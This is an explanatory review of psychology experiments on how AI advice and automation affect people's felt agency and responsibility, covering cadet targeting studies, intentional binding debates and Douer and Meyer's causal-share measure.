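People report feeling less responsible when a machine advises them, even if they can reject the advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, a pilot study with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators and viewed a simplified radar display showing many groups of allies and at most one enemy. They pressed one key to attack or another to hold fire, then confirmed their choice with a second press or changed it.

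When an enemy was present, holding fire always cost the lives of five allies. Attacking killed the enemy, but in some trials it also put 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies at risk, with a probability between 10% and 50% that depended on their distance. Each cadet completed 45 trials at each of three levels of support:

- a basic display, which marked the area around the enemy where allies were at risk
- a risk scale, which added a graded indication of the likely losses
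- a recommendation, which added a "yes" or "no" to attacking in place of the risk scale.

The machine recommended whichever choice had the lower expected losses. If attacking put ten allies at a 40% risk, an average of four would die, fewer than the five lost by holding fire, so the machine recommended attacking. If it put twenty allies at a 30% risk, an average of six would die, so the machine recommended holding fire. The cadets did not know how the recommendations were determined.

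At the end of each level, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The level of support had a large overall effect (partial eta squared 0.36). Ratings were significantly lower with either kind of added support than with the basic display, but the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

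The risk scale made no recommendation, yet the cadets felt about 12 points less responsible when they had it. So a machine doesn't have to propose a decision for people to feel less responsible; doing part of the analysis may be enough.

The size of the drop is uncertain for two reasons. Salatino and colleagues do not mention varying the order of the three levels. If every cadet began with the basic display, fatigue or boredom over 135 trials could explain some of the decline. The question also concerned responsibility, which can fall while the feeling of control stays the same.

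At every level of support, the cadets judged the gap between their confirmation and a tone to be shorter than it was. This binding did not change with the level of support (p = 0.495, partial eta squared 0.02). Salatino and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect, so they could have missed a weaker one.

Differences in design may explain why this result conflicts with the flight-simulator experiment. The cadets always chose for themselves, whereas Berberian's participants lost the choice of heading as soon as automation increased. Binding may fall when a machine takes over the decision but not when it gives advice. The delays also differed. The tone came 200, 500 or 800 ms after the cadets confirmed, and Berberian and colleagues had found no significant effect of automation at 750 ms. The three levels may also have been too similar to affect the immediate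 feeling of agency, as Salatino and colleagues suggest. The pilot study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Salatino and colleagues also admit a flaw in their program, which may have distributed the three delays unevenly between types of trial. They calculated binding by subtracting each estimate from 500 ms, the average delay. If one type of trial had more 800 ms delays, participants would have given longer estimates for it, and their binding would have looked weaker than it was. This casts doubt on another finding, that binding was weaker when an attack put allies at risk (119 ms) than when there was no such risk (147 ms) or no enemy (146 ms). The flaw does not undermine the comparison between levels of support, because each level had fifteen trials at each delay.

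The cadets' behaviour changed much less than their sense of responsibility. The level of support had no significant overall effect on response time. It affected speed only in the trials without an enemy, where the recommendation helped cadets respond faster. Cadets took longer to decide when allies were at risk (4.6 seconds) than when an attack was safe (2.3 seconds) or there was no enemy (2.8 seconds).

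Support also did not significantly change how often the cadets attacked. When allies were at risk, the cadets attacked in 54% of trials. In eight of the fifteen combinations of numbers and risk, or 53%, attacking was expected to lose no more lives than holding fire, so the cadets were already attacking about as often as the expected losses justified. Salatino and colleagues suspect that the expected losses were too easy to work out.

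Advice slightly affected the quality of the choices. Across all trials, the cadets made the choice with the lowest expected losses 94.1% of the time with the basic display, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was statistically significant. The machine's advice was always sound by this standard, so the pilot study does not show whether cadets who felt less responsible would have caught bad advice.

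Salatino and her colleagues followed the pilot with *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets again decided whether to attack, this time with no AI support, an aggressive AI or a conservative AI. They reported less responsibility with either AI than without one. The AI's input also influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. Binding was stronger in those trials than in the others. The pilot found the opposite, which makes it more likely that the timing flaw distorted the pilot's result.

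A third experiment removed the binding measure and added time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with and without AI advice. The advice appeared after participants reviewed the scenario but before they decided. After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility for the decision on the same scale as before.

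Average felt responsibility was 75 without AI and 69 with it (partial eta squared 0.25). Time pressure also lowered it, but only from 73 to 71, and somewhat more in the morally difficult trials. A clerk with 300 payments to clear before noon might therefore report less responsibility mainly because of the deadline rather than the automation.

The 6-point drop is much smaller than the pilot's 25-point difference between the basic display and the recommendation. The experiments differed in many ways, including when participants gave their ratings. Participants who rate a whole block at once may think mainly about how the machine changed their role, while those who rate each decision have just made it and seen the result. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much responsibility a working approver would feel.

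### Giving a command

Some computer assistance in carrying out an action seems to leave felt agency intact when the person selects the action. Coyle describes an experiment he and several colleagues published in 2012, in which participants used a mouse to hit targets on a screen as quickly and accurately as possible. The computer helped by pulling the pointer toward the targets, with four levels of assistance ranging from none to very strong and obvious. Hitting a target produced a beep after a random interval, and participants estimated the length of that interval.

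Participants kept their sense of agency up to a certain level of assistance. Beyond that level, it fell detectably, even though the computer had correctly interpreted what they were trying to do and helped them do it. Coyle suggests that, up to a tipping point, a computer may be able to improve performance with little loss of agency, but he says the finding needs replication. This pattern differs from the steady decline in the flight simulator, where the machine replaced participants' decisions instead of helping to carry them out. People may be able to receive more help with carrying out their own choice than with making it before they feel less agency.

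Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested whether people feel agency over what a computer does on their instruction. They adapted an experiment by Pfister and colleagues. In that experiment, one person's key press prompted another person to act, and the first person showed binding for the other's action but not for its final effect.

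In the first of two online experiments, with 35 participants in the analysis, a key press caused a beep. A synthetic voice then spoke a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants sometimes chose the direction by pressing an arrow key and sometimes pressed the space bar, which left the choice to the computer. They showed binding between their press and the beep but not between the voice and the movement of the square. Choosing the direction made no difference.

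The beep made the sequence unnatural and the square's movement had no consequences, so Didion and colleagues turned the task into a game for a second experiment, with 47 participants in the analysis. A key press now triggered the voice directly, and the voice sent a ghost-shaped character left or right, where it won or lost ten points. Participants with arrow keys steered towards the points in over 99% of trials, so they understood the goal. Participants showed binding between the key press and the voice, but again not between the voice and the character's movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction.

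Participants were asked how much they had caused the character to move. They mostly gave high answers when they had chosen the direction and low ones when the computer had chosen it at random. The answers were low even when the computer's choice won them points, so a good outcome was not enough for them to say they had caused the movement.

The missing binding is harder to interpret because participants judged the gap between a computer's voice and a movement on the screen, rather than a gap that began with their own action. A person could feel responsible for the movement without perceiving those two events as closer together.

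The statistics also limit what the result can show. People's errors changed with the true length of the gap, so Didion and colleagues estimated that pattern and analysed the leftover errors, which average about zero across a whole data set. In the second experiment, the leftover errors averaged 42 ms below zero for the gap between key press and voice, so those for the remaining gap were likely to average above zero, and they did, by 31 ms. A test against zero therefore shows how the gaps compare with each other better than it shows whether binding was present. Didion and colleagues do report a similar pattern in the raw errors from the first experiment. The safer conclusion is that binding was weaker for the final movement than for the computer's immediate response.

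The space-bar condition may be the most relevant to approvers. Participants started the process without choosing the result, like a clerk who presses "Pay next invoice" without seeing which invoice is next. The participants rarely judged that they had caused the result. But an approver normally sees the proposal before pressing, and the experiment does not show how much that would increase the sense of agency.

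### Reports of greater agency from using AI

People who use AI in daily life often say that it gives them more agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Between April and June 2025, they collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed them at home and at work. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives according to their own goals.

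One woman in Singapore credited AI with speeding up her career because it helped her write emails and prepare for meetings. A man in the United States photographed a broken door part he could not name, and a chatbot identified it. Errors did not necessarily weaken the feeling. A business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation, discovered ten hours before the meeting that the chatbot had failed, and made the slides herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her so much overall.

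These reports concern a different kind of agency from the experiments, so the two do not conflict. Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action in the world, and distinguish the perception of that ability from a direct feeling of control over actions and their consequences. A clerk could feel that payment software makes them far more capable at work and still have little sense of having made the £18,400 payment that just left the account. The chatbot users also mostly set their own goals and asked for help, which is closer to giving a command than to confirming an action.

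The sample also limits the findings. Daily users are the people most likely to have found AI worthwhile, and anyone who felt diminished by it may have stopped using it. Several of the researchers work for Google, which also makes chatbots. Still, some participants reported no gains, and others worried that they were losing abilities they valued. One man said he had to resist asking a chatbot for a simple sum because he feared he was "getting dumb".

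### How far the results agree

| Experiment | What the machine does | Can the person reject its choice? | Self-report | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues, confirm only | Prepares the action and waits | No option described | Lower | Weaker at the two longer delays, no significant change at 750 ms |
| Zanatto and colleagues, prompt | Tells the person to press | No | Not measured | Weaker |
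| Salatino and colleagues, pilot | Gives information or a recommendation | Yes | Lower | Unchanged |
| Salatino and colleagues, time pressure | Gives advice | Yes | Lower | Not measured |
| Coyle, assisted pointing | Helps carry out the person's aim | The person sets the aim | None described | Weaker only with strong assistance |
| Didion and colleagues, game | Carries out an instruction or picks at random | Only by choosing the direction in advance | Lower when the computer picks | Same whether or not the person picks |

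Participants consistently reported less causation or responsibility when a machine took over more of the work, gave advice or made the choice. Both AIs in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* had the same effect. However, the questions varied, and the answers may partly reflect what participants knew about the machine's role.

Results for binding are mixed. Binding weakened in the flight simulator, in Zanatto's experiments and with strong assistance in the pointing task. It did not change when cadets received recommendations or when players of the ghost game could no longer choose the direction. Differences in delay and in what participants controlled might explain these mixed results, but the researchers changed several of these features at once. Binding and self-report sometimes disagree, and the explanation depends partly on what binding measures.

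None of these experiments fully tests approval by someone who has the power to refuse. The flight simulator study had a prepared action but described no way to refuse it. The cadets could go against the machine, but they selected the action themselves rather than authorising one it had prepared. A direct test would give two groups of clerks the same filled-in payments and "Release" button, but give only one group a working "Reject" button and time to use it. If felt agency were equally low in both groups, a formal power to refuse would do little to increase approvers' sense of agency.

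## Whether intentional binding measures agency

In the flight simulator, binding and ratings both fell. Among the cadets, ratings of responsibility fell but binding stayed the same. If binding measures the feeling of agency, the cadets felt as much in control with the machine's advice as without it, but judged themselves less responsible. If it measures something else, such as how strongly people see one event as the cause of another, the cadets' time estimates are little evidence of how they felt.

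### The case for the measure

One reason to measure felt agency indirectly is that the experience is faint. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* calls it "phenomenologically thin", meaning that people are usually only slightly aware of it when they act. The payment clerk could easily describe the green message but would struggle to describe the feeling of having caused it.

Binding also changes as one would expect of a measure of agency. It reversed when a magnetic pulse moved people's hands for them. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had a weaker implicit sense of agency over their own actions when they believed another agent had caused those actions. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) report in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* that a 2022 meta-analysis by Zapparoli and colleagues found less agency, often on both implicit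 and explicit measures, in people who follow a partner's lead. An approver is in some ways a follower, because the software initiates the action.

### Causes without intentions

Buehner (2015), in *Awareness of voluntary and involuntary causal actions and their outcomes*, argues that the original experiment confounded agency with causality. The voluntary key press triggered the tone, but the involuntary twitch only came before it, so participants had less reason to see the twitch as the tone's cause.

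Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, had already tried to test whether binding depends on intention or causation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, participants predicted when a light would flash. In one condition they pressed a button to produce the flash, in another a machine pressed the button, and in a baseline condition a signal light came first but did not cause the flash. If binding required an intention, participants should have expected the flash sooner only when they pressed the button themselves. Buehner also found binding when the machine pressed it, and concluded that binding comes from the relation between cause and effect.

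In *Intentional binding without intentional action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to more closely match what people saw and felt. Participants wore a headset that showed a virtual hand and button. In the active condition, they pressed the button by moving their own hand. In the fake-hand condition, they kept still and watched the virtual hand press it. In the no-hand condition, the button went down by itself. A tone followed each press, and participants estimated the delay.

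Binding was equally strong whether participants pressed the button or watched the virtual hand press it, and weaker when the button moved by itself. In *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a post on the blog NeuroBanter, Suzuki's co-author Anil Seth describes a follow-up in which participants reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves than when they watched the virtual hand press it. Reported agency therefore differed between these two conditions, although binding did not.

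Suzuki and colleagues conclude that researchers who link binding to agency must show an effect beyond what causal perception alone would produce. The flight-simulator experiment partly meets this requirement, because the press and the message were much the same whether participants had full control or only confirmed. But when they only confirmed, participants knew that the machine had chosen and set the heading. If that knowledge made their press seem less of a cause, it could have weakened binding without any separate loss of felt agency.

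Intention may still strengthen binding without being necessary for it. Moore, Teufel and colleagues (2013) report results of this kind in *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements*, but the effect was not limited to people's own movements. They suggest that binding is a general feature of how people perceive agents causing things. A clerk who thinks of the software as an agent might then show binding between the software's action and its result without feeling that they caused either.

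### Attempts to repeat the virtual-hand experiment

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, ran versions of the virtual-hand experiment three times, with 26 participants each time, and failed to reproduce the main result. The tone followed the press after 200, 400 or 800 ms (467 ms on average). The table gives participants' average estimates of this delay in milliseconds. Lower estimates mean stronger binding.

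| Version | Participant presses | Virtual hand presses | Button moves by itself | Bayes factor for pressing against watching the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each delay presented separately | 271 | 335 | 308 | 3,194 |
| Delays in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 | 9.5 |
| Random order, with replays of the participant's own movements | 378 | 410 | 411 | 4.1 |

The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, the hypotheses are that the conditions differ and that they do not. Wiesing and Zimmermann treat anything above 3 as substantial evidence of a difference. In all three versions, people's estimates were between 32 and 64 ms shorter when they pressed the button themselves. Watching the virtual hand produced no more binding than watching the button move by itself, and in the first version it produced less.

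It is unclear why the two teams disagree. Wiesing and Zimmermann first suspected a known bias in judging time. When people judge a mixture of short and long intervals, their estimates drift towards the middle of the range, which can hide differences between conditions. But presenting each delay separately did not measurably reduce this drift, and binding was stronger for real presses whether the delays were mixed or separate. They then tentatively suggested that Suzuki's camera-based hand tracker might have lagged or recorded movements imprecisely.

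Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intentions, not causes, produce binding. Their experiments do not quite establish this, because participants who pressed the button also moved their hand and felt it move. Suzuki's experiment had the same difference, as NeuroBanter acknowledges.

A better test compares a voluntary movement with a passive one. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, made this comparison and found no shorter estimates for voluntary movements. Both kinds of movement produced binding when compared with an external event. Kong and colleagues attribute this binding to how the brain combines sensations and predicts their timing.

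If movement alone explained binding, confirming an automated action should not weaken it. A clerk's finger moves the same way whether the clerk or the software chose the payment. The drop in binding in the flight simulator would then need another explanation, such as what participants believed caused the result or how much work came before the press.

### Prediction and procedure

Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort (2019) also doubted that intention matters. According to Woolford and Suzuki, the 2019 paper showed that binding increases with the probability that an action and an effect are causally linked, and not with whether the action is intentional.

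Binding may also depend on expecting an effect, but apparently not on predicting which effect will occur. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which an action was very likely to produce an outcome. Participants showed binding even on trials when no outcome followed, which suggests that expecting one was enough. But Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was no different when participants could predict which effect their action would have. This fits poorly with the comparator model, which relies on such predictions.

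Another objection is that many experiments calculate binding by comparing acting with doing nothing. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound*, ask whether this procedure could account for the effect. Someone who presses a key, unlike someone who only listens, has an intention, but also moves, feels the key and knows when the sequence will start. Woolford and Suzuki avoided a no-action baseline for this reason.

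This objection applies mainly to participants who only watched, whether in the flight simulator or in Zanatto's experiments. Comparisons between confirming and full control have a different weakness, because choosing and setting a heading is more work than waiting to confirm one.

Mental workload can have a large effect on binding. Among prompted participants in Zanatto's first experiment, having to remember the longer list of letters lengthened interval estimates about as much as the prompt itself did, although the letters had nothing to do with who initiated the action. Experimenters who find weaker binding when people confirm should therefore check whether the conditions also differ in how much people have to remember.

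### Sharing control with a person or a computer

Woolford and Suzuki's own experiment separated binding from reported agency more clearly than the virtual-hand experiment had. They recruited 46 students in pairs and gave each student a motorised arm that moved a cursor and pushed back against the hand. The students guided the cursor to one of two virtual buttons, pressed it and estimated the delay before a tone.

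Sometimes participants controlled the cursor alone. Sometimes two students shared a cursor that stayed halfway between their positions. In other blocks, each student shared a cursor with a computer, which picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand through the movement. At the end, participants rated their agreement, from −3 to +3, that they had felt they were intentionally pressing the button.

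| Who controls the cursor | Average rating | Average estimate of a 300 ms delay | Average estimate of a 500 ms delay | Average estimate of a 700 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 2.57 | 314 ms | 489 ms | 682 ms |
| Participant and computer | −2.24 | 341 ms | 491 ms | 632 ms |
| Two participants | 0.24 | 387 ms | 507 ms | 661 ms |

Ratings fell by almost five points when the computer shared control. Average estimates hardly changed, from 495 ms alone to 488 ms with the computer, and the overall effect of who controlled the cursor was not significant (p = 0.30). A person can evidently lose nearly all sense of acting intentionally without any change in average binding.

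When participants shared control, their estimates drifted further towards the middle of the range, a change hidden by the averages. Woolford and Suzuki interpret this as a loss of precision. Binding with the computer would have appeared weaker if the experiment had used only the 300 ms delay, and stronger if it had used only the 700 ms delay. The drift does not explain the flight-simulator result, because automation there lengthened estimates at the two longer delays but not at the shortest.

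Binding did increase with reported agency when two people shared the cursor. Woolford and Suzuki subtracted each participant's average estimate when acting alone from their average when acting with the other student. On this measure, the 22 participants who said they had pressed the button intentionally showed much stronger binding than the 19 who said they had not (Cohen's d = 0.82). Participants who tended to lead the movement also showed stronger binding than those who followed.

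Woolford and Suzuki found no such relationship with the computer, but they were unlikely to detect one because all but two participants gave negative ratings. They therefore had no sizeable group with a strong sense of agency to compare with the rest. The result does not show that binding and felt agency are unrelated when people work with machines.

Woolford and Suzuki suggest that binding depends on how well people can predict the moment of the press. The computer controlled most of the movement, but it moved smoothly and regularly, so participants could tell when the button would go down. Woolford and Suzuki also allow that some participants may have followed the computer intentionally. Participants lost more control than someone approving an automated action does, because a machine physically pulled their hands. If predictable timing can keep binding steady even then, a clerk who confirms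 payments in a regular rhythm could show normal binding while feeling little sense of agency.

### Whether binding and ratings agree

If binding and ratings both measured felt agency, people with stronger binding should report feeling more agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, tested this with 78 people. Participants pressed a key that produced a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, then held down the space bar for as long as the gap seemed to last. In other blocks, they reproduced the gap between two tones played by the computer. After each block of key presses, they rated how confident they were that their presses had produced the tones.

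Participants reproduced shorter gaps when they had pressed the key, so binding occurred, but its strength was barely related to their ratings. The correlations at the three delays were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13, none of them statistically significant. Even the largest would mean the two measures shared only about 3% of their variation. A person's binding at one delay correlated between 0.41 and 0.72 with their binding at another, so the time estimates were not simply too noisy to correlate with anything.

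The other common implicit measure of agency is sensory attenuation, the tendency to perceive the effects of one's own actions as less intense. Dewey and Knoblich also measured this, by comparing how loud a tone seemed when participants produced it and when the computer did. Across the whole sample, sensory attenuation did not correlate significantly with either binding or ratings.

The paper mentions several limits. That their key presses caused the tones was fairly obvious to participants, so they may have answered from that knowledge. The measures might agree better when the cause is less clear. The clock method might also have given a different result. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a medium correlation of 0.3, but not a weak one.

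Defenders of binding can also reply that a measure may follow changes within a person without ranking different people correctly, since some people habitually give short estimates or high ratings. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* reports that some experimental changes affected binding and ratings in the same way, although the two never correlated significantly. Other changes affected them differently. This reply helps an experimenter who compares the same clerks in two conditions, but not a manager who wants to know which of two clerks feels more agency.

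Another reply is that the measures should differ, because binding reflects the feeling of agency and ratings reflect the judgement of agency. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012) found that the two gave different results in a task where actions only sometimes produced an outcome. Dewey and Knoblich describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement and another person's hand moved passively with it. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported agency.

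This reply is hard to test because it can explain any result. Supporters can take agreement between binding and ratings as confirmation of what binding measures, and disagreement as a sign that the two levels of agency have separated. To test the idea, researchers would have to predict which changes will affect only the feeling of agency and which will affect only the judgement.

The two methods of measuring binding may not agree either. Wiesing and Zimmermann report that Siebertz and Jansen (2022) found no correlation between binding measured by the clock method and binding measured by interval estimation. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites Siebertz and Jansen and a 2019 meta-analysis by Tanaka and colleagues for the argument that the clock method is more reliable. In the research on automation, Berberian, Zanatto, Salatino and Didion all had participants judge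 or reproduce whole intervals, so the clock results that first linked binding with intention do not necessarily support their findings.

### Weaknesses of self-report

A mismatch between binding and ratings does not show that binding is at fault, because ratings may be inaccurate too. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* warns that self-reports may be distorted by demand effects, in which participants work out what the researcher expects and answer accordingly, and by hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome changes how they remember the action.

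Experiments on automation are prone to demand effects because participants usually know what the machine does. Woolford and Suzuki told participants at the start of each block who would share the cursor. The low ratings for the computer may therefore partly reflect the instructions, although participants who felt their hand being pulled towards a button also had a good reason to deny pressing it intentionally. Participants gave these ratings only once, at the end of a session of about an hour, so they had to remember and average their experience over many trials.

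Ratings do not always depend on what people know about the procedure. The hidden arrow changed how much control people reported, although they could not see it. A similar design would be difficult with approvers, because they normally need to know that the software has made a proposal. An experimenter could instead give every clerk the same description of the software and vary something they are less likely to notice, such as whether its proposal matches the payment they were about to choose.

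The result of an action can affect self-report as well. A clerk who learns that £18,400 has gone to a fraudster has a motive to say that the software did it. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research showing that people report more agency over positive outcomes than negative ones, and that outcomes affect ratings more consistently than they affect binding. But *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* reports that whether an outcome was good or bad influenced binding but not ratings.

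Intentional binding can vary with whether an outcome is good or bad. In *It's Not My Fault*, Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues (2012) had participants perform actions that led to a monetary gain, a loss or neither. Binding was significantly weaker after a loss than after a gain or a neutral outcome. Participants may have felt less agency over losses, or the losses may have affected their perception of time in some other way. Experiments that compare confirming automated actions with full control therefore need the same proportion of good and bad outcomes in both conditions.

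Differences in question wording also make ratings hard to compare between experiments. Dewey and Knoblich asked how confident participants were that they had produced a tone, while Woolford and Suzuki asked whether participants had felt they were pressing intentionally.

### Measuring agency over the decision

Intentional binding and most agency ratings concern the button press and its effect, but a person who approves an automated action has mainly lost the earlier step of deciding what to do. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) proposes measuring the experience of making a decision separately from the experiences of moving one's body and causing an effect. Kong argues that researchers have concentrated on effects and largely neglected decisions.

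Kong calls the missing part decision-level agency and defines it as the experience of originating and committing to one's own decisions. This experience does not require movement, since someone who decides not to send an angry email can feel like the author of that decision even though nothing happens. Kong also cites an experiment in which participants reported similar agency over a sound whether they believed a movement or a thought had triggered it.

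Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI system will lower people's ratings of agency over a decision but leave measures of agency over its effects unchanged. To test this, Kong proposes comparing choices that people make by themselves with choices they adopt after an AI system strongly recommends one. The cadets' results fit this prediction in part, because the machine's recommendation lowered how responsible they felt for their decisions but did not lower their binding. The flight-simulator results fit it less well, because both binding and participants' ratings of having caused the manoeuvre fell when the machine chose the heading.

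Kong also predicts that disturbances to a decision affect the action and the experience of its effect, which could explain the flight simulator result. But together, the two predictions could fit either result. Kong's example of a disturbance is an abrupt change of intention, so the theory would need to specify when a machine's suggestion disturbs a decision in a similar way.

The definition is also hard to apply to approvers, because it combines originating a decision with committing to it. A clerk who reads the proposed payment, agrees with it and presses "Release" has committed to paying without originating the idea. A clerk who presses the button without looking may have done neither. A single rating of agency over the decision could hide this difference, so an experimenter would do better to ask separately "Was it your idea to make this payment?" and "Did you decide to let it go through?"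 The answers would still be self-reports, with the same weaknesses as other ratings.

### What the measures can establish about an approver

Suppose two groups of clerks release the same payments with the same button, and a green message always appears half a second after each press. One group chooses each payment, while the other confirms the software's choices.

If the only evidence is weaker binding among the clerks who confirm, the experimenter can say that the press and the message seem further apart in time to them. To infer a weaker feeling of agency, the experimenter would also have to rule out differences in workload, predictability and outcomes, and show that both groups saw their press as equally important in causing the payment.

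If only the ratings are lower, the clerks consider themselves less responsible or less in control, depending on which they were asked about. That may be worth knowing, particularly if the company wants to learn how they understand their job. But it would not show that pressing the button feels different, since the clerks may just be describing accurately what the software does.

A drop in both agency ratings and intentional binding would be better evidence that confirming weakens felt agency than a drop in ratings alone. Clerks who give the answers they think the experimenter wants can easily choose a lower rating, but they are less likely to know how their estimates of a half-second gap should change. Both measures could still fall because the clerks believe the software caused the payment, so the experimenter would need to separate that belief from the experience of acting.

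If neither measure changes, the clerks' sense of agency may be intact, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest loss. The experimenter may also have asked the wrong question. Clerks who confirm a payment can truthfully give the highest rating when asked whether their press released it, even if they would also say the decision to make it was never up to them.

These results would not show how much agency a particular clerk felt over a particular payment. Individual time estimates vary too much, and differences in binding between people are a poor predictor of how much agency they report. A company investigating the lost £18,400 therefore could not find out how much agency the clerk had felt by giving them a binding test afterwards.

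## Whether the weaker feeling is a mistake or an accurate report

Even if confirming automated actions weakens people's sense of agency, those who feel they did little may be right. Testing this requires a measure of their contribution that does not depend on how they feel. Douer and Meyer have compared such a measure, their "causal share", with what people say about their own contribution.

Whether the feeling is accurate depends on what the clerk takes it to mean. "I didn't cause this payment" is false, because the money stays in the account until the clerk presses "Release". "My decisions hardly affect which payments go out" may be true, and can be tested using the causal share. Whether "I couldn't have stopped this one" is true depends on what the clerk was able to find out and do.

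### How the causal share works

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone learns it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time is much easier to predict, so its entropy is only about 0.29 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which means multiplying each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and reversing the sign.

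Let X be the clerk's decision and Y the software's output. H(X) is the uncertainty about the clerk's decision for someone who doesn't know what the software recommended. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does know. The causal share is the proportion that remains:

Causal share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the software's output determines what the clerk will do, and 1 if the output does not help predict the clerk's decision.

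H(X|Y) is the entropy of the two variables together minus the entropy of the software's output: H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y). Douer and Meyer give this formula in their original account of the model, but a misprint in their report of the experiments has H(X) in place of H(Y).

Suppose the software recommends releasing 80% of payments and holding 20%, and the clerk follows it 95% of the time in both cases.

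| | Clerk releases | Clerk holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software says "release" | 76% | 4% | 80% |
| Software says "hold" | 1% | 19% | 20% |
| Total | 77% | 23% | 100% |

The four combinations of software output and clerk decision have an entropy of 1.008 bits, and the software's output alone has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The difference, 0.286 bits, is the uncertainty that remains about the clerk's decision once the output is known. The clerk's decisions have an entropy of 0.778 bits, so the clerk's causal share is 0.286 / 0.778, or about 0.37. A clerk who follows the software 99% of the time has a share of about 0.11, and one who always follows it has a share of 0.

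The share of 0.37 is a proportion of uncertainty, so it does not mean that the clerk decided 37% of the payments. The clerk departs from the software only once in twenty payments, but these few departures are unpredictable and account for much of the uncertainty.

The calculation also assumes that behaviour is stable. If a clerk checks payments carefully in January but has stopped by June, a single figure for the year describes neither period. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times in such cases.

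### When a rational approver has a small share

Douer and Meyer first applied the model to a weapon system that identifies targets and involves an operator in the decision to fire. In their model, the operator and the machine observe different evidence, and the operator is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the machine is. They measure how well each can tell targets from other objects by its sensitivity, which is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average reading for other objects. A sensitivity of zero means the readings don't help distinguish the two.

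The operator's share falls as the machine's sensitivity rises, and grows as the operator's own sensitivity rises. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the share drops below 20%, and at more than three times, it is close to zero. The share is larger if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. An operator who cares much more than the designers about not hitting civilians has reason to rely less on the machine, even if it is better at telling who is a civilian.

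These operators can have small shares even though they are always free to override the machine. If time pressure plays no part, the model gives the same share whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator intervenes. By this measure, a clerk who watches payments go out and can stop them may contribute as much as a clerk who approves them.

### Whether people know how much they contribute

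Douer and Meyer tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and the students had to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so the students could not be certain. A small square showed how a computer aid classified the item, red for defective and green for intact.

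Douer and Meyer varied how much the lengths overlapped to give half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half a sensitivity of 2.3. Each student worked with two aids, one with a sensitivity of 1, which classified 69% of items correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3, which classified 87% correctly. Four in ten items were defective. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They judged 100 items with each aid, the first 50 for practice, and learned the result after every decision.

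Douer and Meyer then compared three figures. The theoretical share is what a perfectly rational person would have had in the same position. The measured share comes from the students' actual decisions. For the self-rating, students used a scale from 1 to 7 to say how much they had used the aid, whether they had relied on it more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without it. A high average means they thought they had contributed a lot.

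A second experiment set the sensitivity of 30 students at 1 and gave them two aids with a sensitivity of 2.3. One aid weighted the two kinds of error the way the students' scoring did. The other was extremely cautious, flagging 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. Only 51% of the items it flagged were defective, so a rational student would rely on it much less than on the first.

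| Student's ability | Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, balanced | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

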